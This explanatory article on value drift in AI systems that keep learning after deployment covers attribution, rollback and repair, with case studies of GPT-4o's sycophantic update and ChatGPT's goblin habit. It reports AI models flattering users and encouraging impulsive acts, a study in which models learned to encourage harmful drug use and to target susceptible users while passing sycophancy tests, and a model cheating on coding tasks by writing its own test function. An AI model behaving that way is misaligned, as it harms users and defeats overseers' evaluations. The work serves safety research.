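# Tracing and reversing value drift in AI systems that keep learning after deployment

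## How deployed systems keep learning, and what it means to trace and reverse a change

Value drift in an AI system is an unintended change, over successive updates, in what the system tends to pursue, prefer or refuse, as shown in its behavior. It can happen in any system that keeps learning after release, either because its developer keeps retraining it on user feedback or because the system writes notes that it later reads back. For example, a chatbot may become more flattering, or a coding assistant more willing to help with an attack. The developers then want to know which experiences caused the change and how much of it they can undo.

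Most of these systems are large language models, programs that produce text (and, with the right tools, actions) by predicting one piece of text after another. Few models in public use update themselves continually, so most of what researchers know about drift comes from ordinary training runs, which they can stop, copy and rerun.

### Weights, checkpoints and the stages of training

A language model's response to a given input depends on its weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. In each training step, software runs the model on a small batch of examples and computes a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output was from the desired one. It then computes the gradient, which shows whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. A setting called the learning rate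 controls the size of these moves.

Training repeats this step many thousands of times, each time starting from the weights that the previous step produced, so the effect of an example depends partly on the examples that came before and after it. The finished weights contain no record of which examples changed them. However, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Putting an old checkpoint back into service is called a rollback.

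*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning, divides the training of language models into three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in books, websites and academic papers. The resulting model can continue a text but is poor at following instructions or holding a conversation. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on instructions paired with good responses. The third stage trains it on human preferences, using pairs of responses to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses these pairs directly to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. An older method trains a separate reward model to predict people's judgments and then applies reinforcement learning. The language model makes its own attempts at a task,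 called rollouts, a reward signal scores them, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Everything after pretraining is called post-training.

Training usually ends before release. Writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in 2026, Fazl Barez describes the standard sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*. The developer may collect feedback and train a successor, but the deployed model doesn't learn from its conversations and remains the same model that testers examined. Once a model is updated during deployment, the test results describe an earlier version than the one people are using.

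### Learning in the conversation, in a store and in the weights

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of learning after release by what changes. At the in-context level, the system adapts its answers to information it picks up during a conversation, and the adaptation ends with the session. At the storage level, the system writes to a store outside the model, such as a chatbot's memory of its user, an agent's files or a searchable collection of documents, and reads from it in later sessions. The weights stay the same. At the parameter level, experience after release changes the weights or, in some designs, the way the system's parts connect.

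Learning within the conversation and through a store are already common in commercial chatbots and agents. Learning in the weights is still mainly a research subject, though a few products come close, including the coding model Composer, which Cursor retrains on users' reactions. A system can learn at several levels at once, and a store or a set of weights may be specific to one user or shared by all.

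Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions that a provider releases and fine-tuning that a user orders once, because neither is continuous or autonomous. This exclusion is reasonable for their purpose of testing systems that change between tests, but it matters less for tracing and reversing changes. A weight update works by the same arithmetic whether a release manager or an automatic schedule triggers it, so researchers can learn a good deal about causes and repairs from a new release that behaves badly. They can learn less from it about feedback over time, in which users react differently to a changed model and the model then learns from those reactions.

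What a repair involves depends on the level at which the change occurred. Barez points out that an operator who finds a harmful document in a store can delete it, but nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Deleting a memory is more complicated once an agent has acted on it or copied it elsewhere. A model's skills and safety training also share the same weights, so learning aimed at one can disturb the other.

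### What counts as value drift

Pacchiardi and colleagues divide behavior into capabilities (what a system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do under given conditions). Propensities include what the system refuses, whether it is honest, and how it talks to people. Value drift is a change in propensities.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measures how a model's values change during training. The researchers asked successive checkpoints of a model 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and collected five answers to each. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed. The paper defines a model's value on a topic as the average probability of each stance, and drift as the difference in that average between two checkpoints. When the team fine-tuned Llama-3-3B, a small open model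 from Meta, on a collection of real chatbot conversations called WildChat, the probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of the training steps. The same model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, moved toward support instead. People use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions and rarely choose them for their views on immigration.

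Value drift is different from catastrophic forgetting, the standard term for a sharp drop in performance on old tasks when a model trains on new ones. Bhatia and colleagues checked for forgetting with standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and found no loss, even though their models' stances had changed. But forgetting can also cause value drift when it changes a model's tendencies. For example, a model may stop refusing harmful requests because new training has overwritten what it learned about refusing.

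A system prompt is the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. Editing it can change a model's manner overnight, but the model has learned nothing, somebody made the edit on purpose, and restoring the old text undoes it. Anyone investigating apparent drift should rule out such an edit early. Notes that a system writes into its own memory are closer to drift. Like the system prompt, they are text placed in front of the model, but they build up from experience and nobody at the developer chose them.

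All of these definitions rest on behavior, which is only indirect evidence of goals. Bhatia and colleagues treat values as hidden variables and stances as their visible traces. Barez suggests that a model might also learn to recognize the style of a test and behave more cautiously there than elsewhere.

For *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B in two or three stages on mixtures of survey answers typical of Democrats and of Republicans. Each model's score was the share of its partisan answers that matched the Democratic majority. The team then added a prompt telling the model to disregard earlier instructions and pick the other party's answer. Among two-stage models that ended with a Democratic lean (any score above 0.6), those that had been neutral after the first stage switched on 39% of their Democratic answers,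 while those that had been Republican switched on 2%. Because the category is broad, part of the gap may reflect how strong the lean was. Even so, models in the same category differed greatly in how firmly they held the preference, and the difference came from their training history.

### Three routes to a change of values

The 2026 series of posts *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, considers how learning during deployment could change an agent's goals. The third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes three ways this could happen.

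One source of drift is training under conditions the developer no longer controls. During post-training, a company picks the tasks, drops those that reward bad behavior and mixes in examples that keep the model's character steady. A system that keeps learning at work learns from whatever the work rewards. One comparison is with people who bill by the hour and grow less honest about their hours, or who earn by engagement and start to put attention ahead of truth. Barez describes how drift can happen without a bad actor. Users often push back when a model refuses, saying for instance that they are security professionals, and some of them are telling the truth. If updates favor whatever satisfies users, they reward the model for giving in, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less.

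An agent's values can also change when it reflects on its goals. An agent that should be both helpful and harmless will meet cases where it cannot be both, and it may reason out a rule for which comes first. Subramani and colleagues expect such reasoning to lead at times to what Richard Ngo has called value systematization, in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one, much as a person with ordinary moral views may become a utilitarian. Reflection can also begin when developers train a model to examine its own values, when human wishes are undefined, or when a discovery undermines the concepts behind a value (an agent that cares about conscious welfare might conclude that consciousness does not exist). Unlike a chatbot without memory, an agent with memory can keep such conclusions after a conversation ends. Whether agents will question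 their highest-level goals at all is an open question, and Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that several other researchers disagree with them.

Values may also spread between copies of a model running at the same time. If the copies share a memory store or weight updates, what one picks up can reach the rest. Coding agents that work on the same task and read the same instruction file already do this in a small way. Alex Mallen, whose argument the post takes up, worries that the values that spread best would be those that favor long-term influence, because a copy that wants such influence has a motive to write that goal into shared memory, unlike a copy with a harmless quirk. The routes can also combine, as when poor incentives at work give an agent a bad goal, reflection makes the goal general, and shared memory passes it on.

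Of the three, unintended value shifts from training data have been documented, as in the WildChat result. Lasting reflection and direct spread through shared memory are still mostly predictions, and *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* itself calls current models very weak continual learners.

The authors think the severity of the risk depends on two properties of the updates. Updates are bounded if they cannot carry the system arbitrarily far from the checkpoint that testers examined before release, and legible if people can read what changed. A notes file with a size limit is both. Open-ended changes to the weights are usually neither, although both properties come in degrees and researchers may learn to interpret some weight updates. When updates are bounded and legible, a developer can find a new goal by opening a file, notice when the same idea turns up in other copies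 of the system, and remove the memories if behavior strays too far. None of this works when updates are unbounded and opaque. An agent can copy a text file that defines its personality much more easily than it could steal its own weights, but the authors still worry more about opaque shared memory.

### Tracing as a question about a missing experience

Tracing a change means asking what the model would do now if it had not had a particular experience. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) give the usual formal version in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*. An experience's influence is the difference in some measure of behavior, such as the loss on a test example, between the actual model and a model trained without that experience.

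A model with a single weight shows what this involves. The weight starts at 0, and each lesson moves it halfway toward the lesson's value. If the lessons are 1, 1 and 0, the weight goes from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.75, then down to 0.375. Without the first lesson, it goes from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.25. The first lesson's influence on the final weight is therefore 0.375 − 0.25 = 0.125. It originally moved the weight by 0.5, but each of the two later lessons halved its remaining influence.

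For a real network, Wang and colleagues start from an approximation with the same structure. If example $z$ had been missing from step $s$ of a run with $T$ steps, the loss $\ell$ on a test example $v$ would have changed by about

$$\eta_s \, \nabla \ell(\theta_T, v)^{\top} \left[ \prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_k H_k) \right] \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z).$$

Here $\theta_s$ is the weights at step $s$, $\theta_T$ the final weights, $\eta$ the learning rate, $H_k$ the curvature of the loss and $I$ the identity matrix. The term on the right is the push that the example gave when training reached it. The product in brackets carries that push through every later step, and the gradient on the left converts the result into a change in test loss. In the one-number model the learning rate is ½ and the curvature is 1, so each later step halves the push. The calculation is exact in that model but approximate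 in a network, because removing an example also changes the later weights and therefore the curvatures there.

A lesson's effect therefore depends on when it is learned. Leaving out the lesson 0 raises the result from 0.375 to 0.75 when it comes last, but changes nothing when it comes first, because the weight is already at 0. Influence functions are formulas that estimate an example's effect from gradients at the finished model. Wang and colleagues' main objection to them is that they give identical examples identical scores wherever they fell in training. Researchers use such estimates anyway because, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes, retraining without each example in turn usually takes too much computation.

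Removing experiences one at a time can also mislead when several of them teach the same thing. Leaving out either lesson with value 1 lowers the final weight by 0.125, which suggests that leaving out both would lower it by 0.25. Leaving out both actually lowers it by 0.375, to 0, because when only one is missing, the other partly makes up for it. Drift from thousands of similar conversations could well follow the same pattern, so that removing any one of them changes little. *GUDA* (2026), a method for diffusion models (the kind behind many image generators), therefore measures the effect of a whole group of examples. The reference result comes from training a model on everything except the group, and GUDA approximates it with less computation by making the existing model unlearn the group.

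### Four ways to reverse a change

If the first lesson in the one-number model was a mistake, restoring the checkpoint from before that lesson resets the weight to 0. This is certain to remove the mistake, but it also removes everything the model learned afterward.

A developer who logged each update could try subtracting the 0.5 that the lesson added. That gives 0.375 − 0.5 = −0.125, a value that no sequence of these lessons could have produced. Later lessons had already reduced the contribution to 0.125, so subtracting the full 0.5 removes too much.

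Replaying means going back to the starting checkpoint and running the remaining lessons again in order. The result is 0.25, which is the counterfactual answer. Replaying requires a full record of the lessons, a saved copy of the starting checkpoint and the computing time for a second run.

The fourth option is to leave the training history unchanged and train further to correct the result. Another lesson of 0 takes the weight from 0.375 to 0.1875, which overshoots the target of 0.25. A lesson of 0.125 would reach the target, but choosing it requires knowing the target in advance. Each corrective lesson also halves the remaining effect of the good lessons along with that of the bad one.

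Replaying the log assumes that the later lessons would have been the same without the first one, which may not hold in a deployed system. Suppose the third lesson was a 0 because users complained when the weight was 0.75, but at 0.5 they would have been content and supplied another 1. Without the first lesson, the weight would then have gone to 0.5 and on to 0.75. Removing that lesson would therefore have raised the final weight, whereas replaying the log without it lowers the final weight.

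Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, analyzes this difference in general terms. Replay holds the logged data fixed, while what Rege calls conditional intervention lets the altered learner collect new data from that point on. Both give the same answer when later data does not depend on the learner. Otherwise their answers can differ, even in sign, and Rege proves that replay information cannot, in general, determine the interventional answer. That answer can be recovered in a narrower setting, where the learner affects later data only through its choice of actions, the probabilities of those choices are known, and the log covers the actions the altered learner would have taken. A chatbot whose users change their habits in response to it does not meet these conditions, and no company can rerun six months of deployment to measure the effect directly. For such a system, replay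 can still remove a lesson's direct effect on the weights, but not its effect on what users later taught the system.

Liu and colleagues tried versions of subtraction and further training on their Democratic- and Republican-leaning models. To subtract, they scaled down the weight update from the final training stage. When that stage had turned a Republican-leaning model Democratic, 59% of the Democratic answers in the two-stage runs flipped to Republican. When it had only kept a lean created by the first stage, either 1% or none of the answers flipped. Subtraction seems to work when the developer has found the update that caused the change, so it depends on tracing.

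The team used further training to try to bring eleven models, with Democratic scores from 0.00 to 0.99, to an even balance. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on nearly balanced data worked for all eleven. DPO on balanced data left the models near their starting scores, and the most one-sided models needed data with a clear majority of opposing opinions to reach balance. For some starting models, training paths that included GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, never reached balance with any data mixture.

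Models corrected back to neutral still behaved differently from models that had never leaned. When prompted to pick the other side's answer, two-stage models that had been neutral all along switched on 58% of the answers at stake, while models that later training had brought back to neutral from a partisan lean switched on 5% to 7%. Both groups scored in the same neutral range, so a developer who checked only the score would have called the repair complete.

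## GPT-4o in April 2025: withdrawing a whole update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. By April 29 it had restored the previous version because the new one was sycophantic, meaning it tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29 and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2.

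### From release to rollback

The update reached all of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users on Friday, April 25, and complaints started at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes a chatbot that told people they were geniuses. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it said the idea had potential. More worryingly, OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

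On Sunday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the recent updates "too sycophant-y and annoying", CTV News reported. Late that night the company changed the system prompt as a stopgap while engineers restored the old weights. Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the two prompts and found that OpenAI had replaced an instruction to try to match the user's "vibe" with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" phrase had not caused the sycophancy, and other observers said it had been in the prompt for much longer, although an OpenAI employee had said publicly that the launch prompt had unintended effects.

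OpenAI began the full rollback on Monday, April 28, and spread it over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. Free users got the earlier version back overnight, and paying users were due to get it later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder (2025).

### What the update combined

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since its launch in May 2024. For each update, the company tests many small post-training changes separately and then merges them into a single model. The April update included changes to the use of user feedback, to memory and to how recent the data was. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers.

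The reward in OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several signals, such as scores for correctness, helpfulness and safety. OpenAI believes that the April changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not say what that signal measures or how much weight each signal had.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the honest answer 0.3 and the flattering one 0.7. If the ratings have 20% of the total weight, the honest answer gets 0.70 overall and the flattering one 0.62, so training favors honesty. Now suppose a second change adds another signal with the same bias and the same weight. The primary signal's weight falls to 60%, the honest answer gets 0.60 and the flattering one 0.64, so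 training favors flattery. Either change would have looked harmless by itself, which matches OpenAI's description of changes that each seemed beneficial but may have made the model more flattering in combination.

### Why the tests did not stop it

Before a launch, OpenAI runs the model on fixed sets of test questions, has experienced staff talk to it, and gives it to a small share of users in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with those of people using the current model. Results on the fixed tests were generally good, but none of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy. The A/B results were good too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred the winning candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

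This result was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to earn thumbs-up clicks should do well on such a test whether it earns them by giving better answers or by praising users.

OpenAI says that some expert testers found the model's behavior slightly off, but that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, unless the channel didn't count as part of formal testing. Both agree that OpenAI had good metrics but subjective doubts from its own experts, and that it launched the model because users in the A/B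 test had liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when the metrics look good.

### How firmly OpenAI established the cause

The complaints began with the release, and OpenAI responded by restoring the earlier weights, so something in the update almost certainly made the model more sycophantic. Which part did so is much less certain. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. In its first account, three days earlier, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, writing that teams examined the ingredients of HH and found that training had caused the problem by giving too much weight to exchanges users liked.

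None of these accounts describes leave-out retraining, in which OpenAI would have trained the same update again without the thumbs signal and measured how sycophantic the result was. The company may have had something close to it, since its engineers had built many candidates with slightly different recipes, but it published no such comparison. On the public evidence, OpenAI inferred the cause from the recipe and from what it already knew about user feedback. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a theoretical paper on preference training, cites OpenAI's account among evidence that is mostly observational and does not cleanly separate possible causes. (OpenAI got further with a later oddity, ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, which it traced to one reward signal.)

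The separate tests before the merge don't fill this gap, because they showed only what each change did when added alone, and OpenAI was not yet checking launches for sycophancy. Even a leave-out run would have needed careful interpretation. In the invented example, removing either of the two biased signals makes the honest answer win again, so each signal would look fully responsible, the opposite of what happens with two redundant lessons. Retraining without the thumbs signal could have shown whether removing it was enough to fix the model, but not whether it was the only cause.

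### Whether training on approval produces flattery

Meta ran the closest thing to the missing comparison. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a user would attach a heart emoji to an answer from the Meta AI chatbot. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on the predicted hearts. They randomly assigned real users to one of the three, with at least a million prompts for each.

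| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received, against baseline | Answers containing "bye" | Helpfulness score, against baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% | baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The models became more cheerful, and the one with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. The team attributed this habit to the training data, in which messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because people often leave one as they end a conversation. Since the models differed only in that weight, the experiment shows that a reward for user approval can change a production chatbot's personality. It is weaker evidence about flattery, because Han and colleagues did not measure whether the models praised bad ideas or agreed with false claims.

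An earlier experiment produced harmful agreement with simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small safety-trained Llama model on conversations that a second model had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. In one setting, the users wanted to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs, and rewarded encouragement. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage them. When only 2% of users rewarded such answers, the model learned to recognize those users from cues in their backgrounds, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

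The simulation can't show how many real people behave like this, because the researchers instructed the simulated users to do so. But it suggests that OpenAI's planned sycophancy tests could miss some of the problem. Williams and colleagues' models often scored about the same on standard sycophancy benchmarks after training as before, and the model that had learned to target 2% of users scored no differently from the original.

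People prefer agreeable answers slightly on average, but strongly in some cases. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded answers from three collections of human preferences. For each collection, they calculated the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where paid workers rated answers as if they had written the requests; 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions; and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. But for moral and interpersonal claims that were wrong, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

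With both ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and Chatbot Arena's votes, the person rating the answer also asked the question. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, suspected after the April update that sycophancy comes from this arrangement. The Chatbot Arena figure is consistent with that, although the collections also differ in their questions and raters.

The main counter-evidence comes from models whose developers publish a checkpoint after each stage of training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy benchmarks on the checkpoints of OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. After supervised fine-tuning, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

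This is a serious objection to the common view that human preferences are the main source of sycophancy. It is a weaker objection to OpenAI's explanation, which concerns a jump in sycophancy between two versions of a model that had both been through supervised fine-tuning. The open models also learned from fixed preference pairs, without a reward for thumbs-up clicks. OpenAI's pretrained models may also differ from the open ones. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that an earlier finding of sycophancy in pretrained models did not replicate on OpenAI's. Probably the earlier training stages make most chatbots fairly sycophantic, and a badly weighted approval signal can then make them more so.

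ChatGPT's memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Their profiles were synthetic and the test did not reproduce ChatGPT's memory, but the result is another reason not to attribute the sycophancy entirely to thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback.

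### What the rollback restored and what it lost

Restoring the earlier checkpoint removed every effect of the April training on the model's weights, so OpenAI did not need to know which change had caused the flattery. But users also lost the improvements until OpenAI could add them again in a later version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* had said the April version was better at deciding when to save memories and at solving STEM problems.

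OpenAI restored the March 27 update, known internally as GG, which was also sycophantic. Altman had complained about the last couple of updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI stopped at GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI kept an adjusted system prompt on the restored model, but it acknowledges in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that system prompts have less influence than post-training.

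OpenAI later reduced sycophancy further through training. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. The main non-reasoning model scored 0.052 on OpenAI's sycophancy test, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These figures compare two different models, so they do not isolate the effect of the new reward.

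Many people were attached to GPT-4o by the time OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed the older model from ChatGPT. After complaints, OpenAI restored it for paying users within about a week (SiliconANGLE, 2025). When OpenAI retired it in February 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it each day, but some of them protested, partly because they found its replacement cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

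A rollback also cannot undo effects outside the model. People who were told that weekend that their plan was brilliant or their anger justified may have acted on it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom were hospitalized and three of whom died. These cases cannot be attributed specifically to the few days of the April update, and the wider period in which they occurred includes the use of GG, the version OpenAI restored. OpenAI did not say in either of its accounts what happened to the memories the withdrawn model had saved about its users, or to the thumbs-up clicks it had collected. If OpenAI used those clicks in later training, they could have passed on some of the same bias.

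OpenAI used the same remedy in June 2025, when it withdrew a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after release. That time, its automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content.

Both cases were about as easy as such repairs get. The change was recent and sudden, so people or monitoring software noticed it within days, and it had arrived in a single release. OpenAI had kept the previous weights and knew they worked, because it had just been running them for hundreds of millions of people. By going back, it lost only a few weeks of improvements. The flattery already present in GG was harder to remove because useful gains had arrived in the same update. If sycophancy had grown a little with each of the five updates, no single release would have stood out, and a clean rollback could have undone most of a year's work.

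## ChatGPT's goblins: a habit traced to one reward signal

In late 2025, or possibly earlier, ChatGPT began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors, and did so more often as new models came out. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on April 29, traces the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The goblins were mostly harmless, and some people liked them. But unlike the flattery in GPT-4o's withdrawn update, the habit grew over several releases, and OpenAI described its search for the cause in some detail.

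### From a word count to one personality

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked colleagues to include them in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. It published only these relative increases, so the words may still have been very rare.

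Users and employees noticed a bigger rise in goblin mentions with GPT-5.4, so OpenAI investigated again. ChatGPT let people choose a personality, which added a system prompt to their conversations. The prompt for the Nerdy personality described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of all goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as a response without that personality.

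The prompt would explain some of this, since a model told to be playful will use more whimsical words. But it does not explain why mentions of goblins became more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that something in its personality training was amplifying them.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning attempts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with attempts at the same task that did not. The reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately. It gave higher scores to the attempts with creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

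Comparing attempts at the same task keeps differences between tasks from creating a misleading link between goblins and reward. A request for a fantasy story, for example, might lead to both more goblins and higher scores for playfulness, even if the word itself had no effect on the score. But an answer that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways, so the word itself may not be what raised the score. OpenAI could have checked this by replacing the goblin with something duller, leaving the rest of the answer unchanged and scoring it again, but it reports no such test.

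The 76.2% is a share of datasets and doesn't measure how much higher the scores were. Even a slight preference can have a large effect, though, because training applies it repeatedly. If one answer in 1,000 mentioned a goblin and each round of training raised the odds of a mention by 5% (both numbers are invented), about 12% of answers would mention one after 100 rounds.

OpenAI looked for the reward signal that had favored the model's goblin-filled attempts, whereas most methods of training data attribution look for the examples that led to a behavior. Looking for the signal makes sense in reinforcement learning because the model produces its own training data. If engineers had deleted the attempts with the most goblins and resumed training, the same reward would have favored new attempts that mentioned goblins. There are also far fewer reward signals than attempts, so a developer can check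 each signal.

OpenAI doesn't say why the model mentioned goblins in the first place or why the Nerdy signal favored them. A reward can only reinforce goblin mentions if the model already produces them occasionally.

### How the habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of goblin mentions came from other conversations. To find out whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the prompt had tripled from 10% to 30%, the rate without it might have tripled from 0.1% to 0.3%. One personality could therefore account for most of the goblin mentions while the habit also grew in other conversations.

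OpenAI concluded that the wider habit probably came from the Nerdy training. That is the most likely explanation, but the two curves would also have risen together if another part of the training had favored whimsical metaphors under every prompt.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of spread in a controlled experiment partly inspired by OpenAI's account. The researchers fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on answers that mentioned goblins under a single system prompt, then measured how often the models mentioned goblins under that prompt and others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Llama mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its answers under that prompt and 50.5% under the others. When the training prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit hardly spread, and the rate was 61.9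 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others.

The team's explanation is that a model has a default persona that influences its behavior under every prompt. Training changes this persona if the training prompt puts the model in an internal state similar to the default. Otherwise, the change is more local. Across four behaviors and 15 training prompts, habits did tend to spread less when the training prompt put the model in a state further from the default (the average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama).

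This seems consistent with OpenAI's explanation. The Nerdy persona is a long way from a plain assistant, but a habit that is 78 times as common under one prompt has not spread very much. Zhao and colleagues also found that earlier training can make a habit spread further. They first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, and it then mentioned them in 46.4% of its answers under a range of prompts. Further goblin training under a persona prompt raised the rate under other prompts to 68.0%. When they gave only the persona training to a fresh model, the rate under other prompts was 0.4%.

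The goblins in this experiment came from supervised examples, whereas OpenAI's came from a reward. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen with reinforcement learning under a programmer prompt, and it learned to cheat on coding tasks by supplying its own test function. It cheated in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to cheat. This suggests that a rewarded habit can also spread to other prompts, at least when the model learns it under an ordinary prompt like that one.

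### Reused outputs and the next model

OpenAI thinks a feedback loop then reinforced the habit. The reward favored a playful style, and some of the high-scoring answers mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned them more often in later attempts. OpenAI used some of the model's attempts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the model even more likely to mention goblins.

Once goblin answers are in the fine-tuning data, training on them teaches the habit without the reward, and can pass it to a new model that never trained on that reward. If the reused answers had lost their Nerdy prompt, the model would have learned the goblin habit as part of its default behavior. Zhao and colleagues' later persona training spread widely under that same condition. OpenAI does not say whether the prompts stayed attached.

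GPT-5.5 inherited the habit because OpenAI had started training it before finding the cause. Its supervised fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had without that personality. When Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters, the result looked more like a goblin, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

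The increase in GPT-5.5 is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. It is weaker evidence that the reused answers caused the increase, because OpenAI does not say whether GPT-5.5's reinforcement learning still included the Nerdy reward.

### Four repairs

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The retirement changed the prompts the model received but not its weights. If former Nerdy users' chats had then mentioned goblins at the average rate for the other settings, total mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds without any weakening of the habit in the weights.

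The company also removed the reward signal and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. Both repairs deal with the cause, but they only help models trained afterward. The filter also catches only the words someone thought to list, so if the Nerdy reward encouraged other mannerisms, examples of those could still be in the data.

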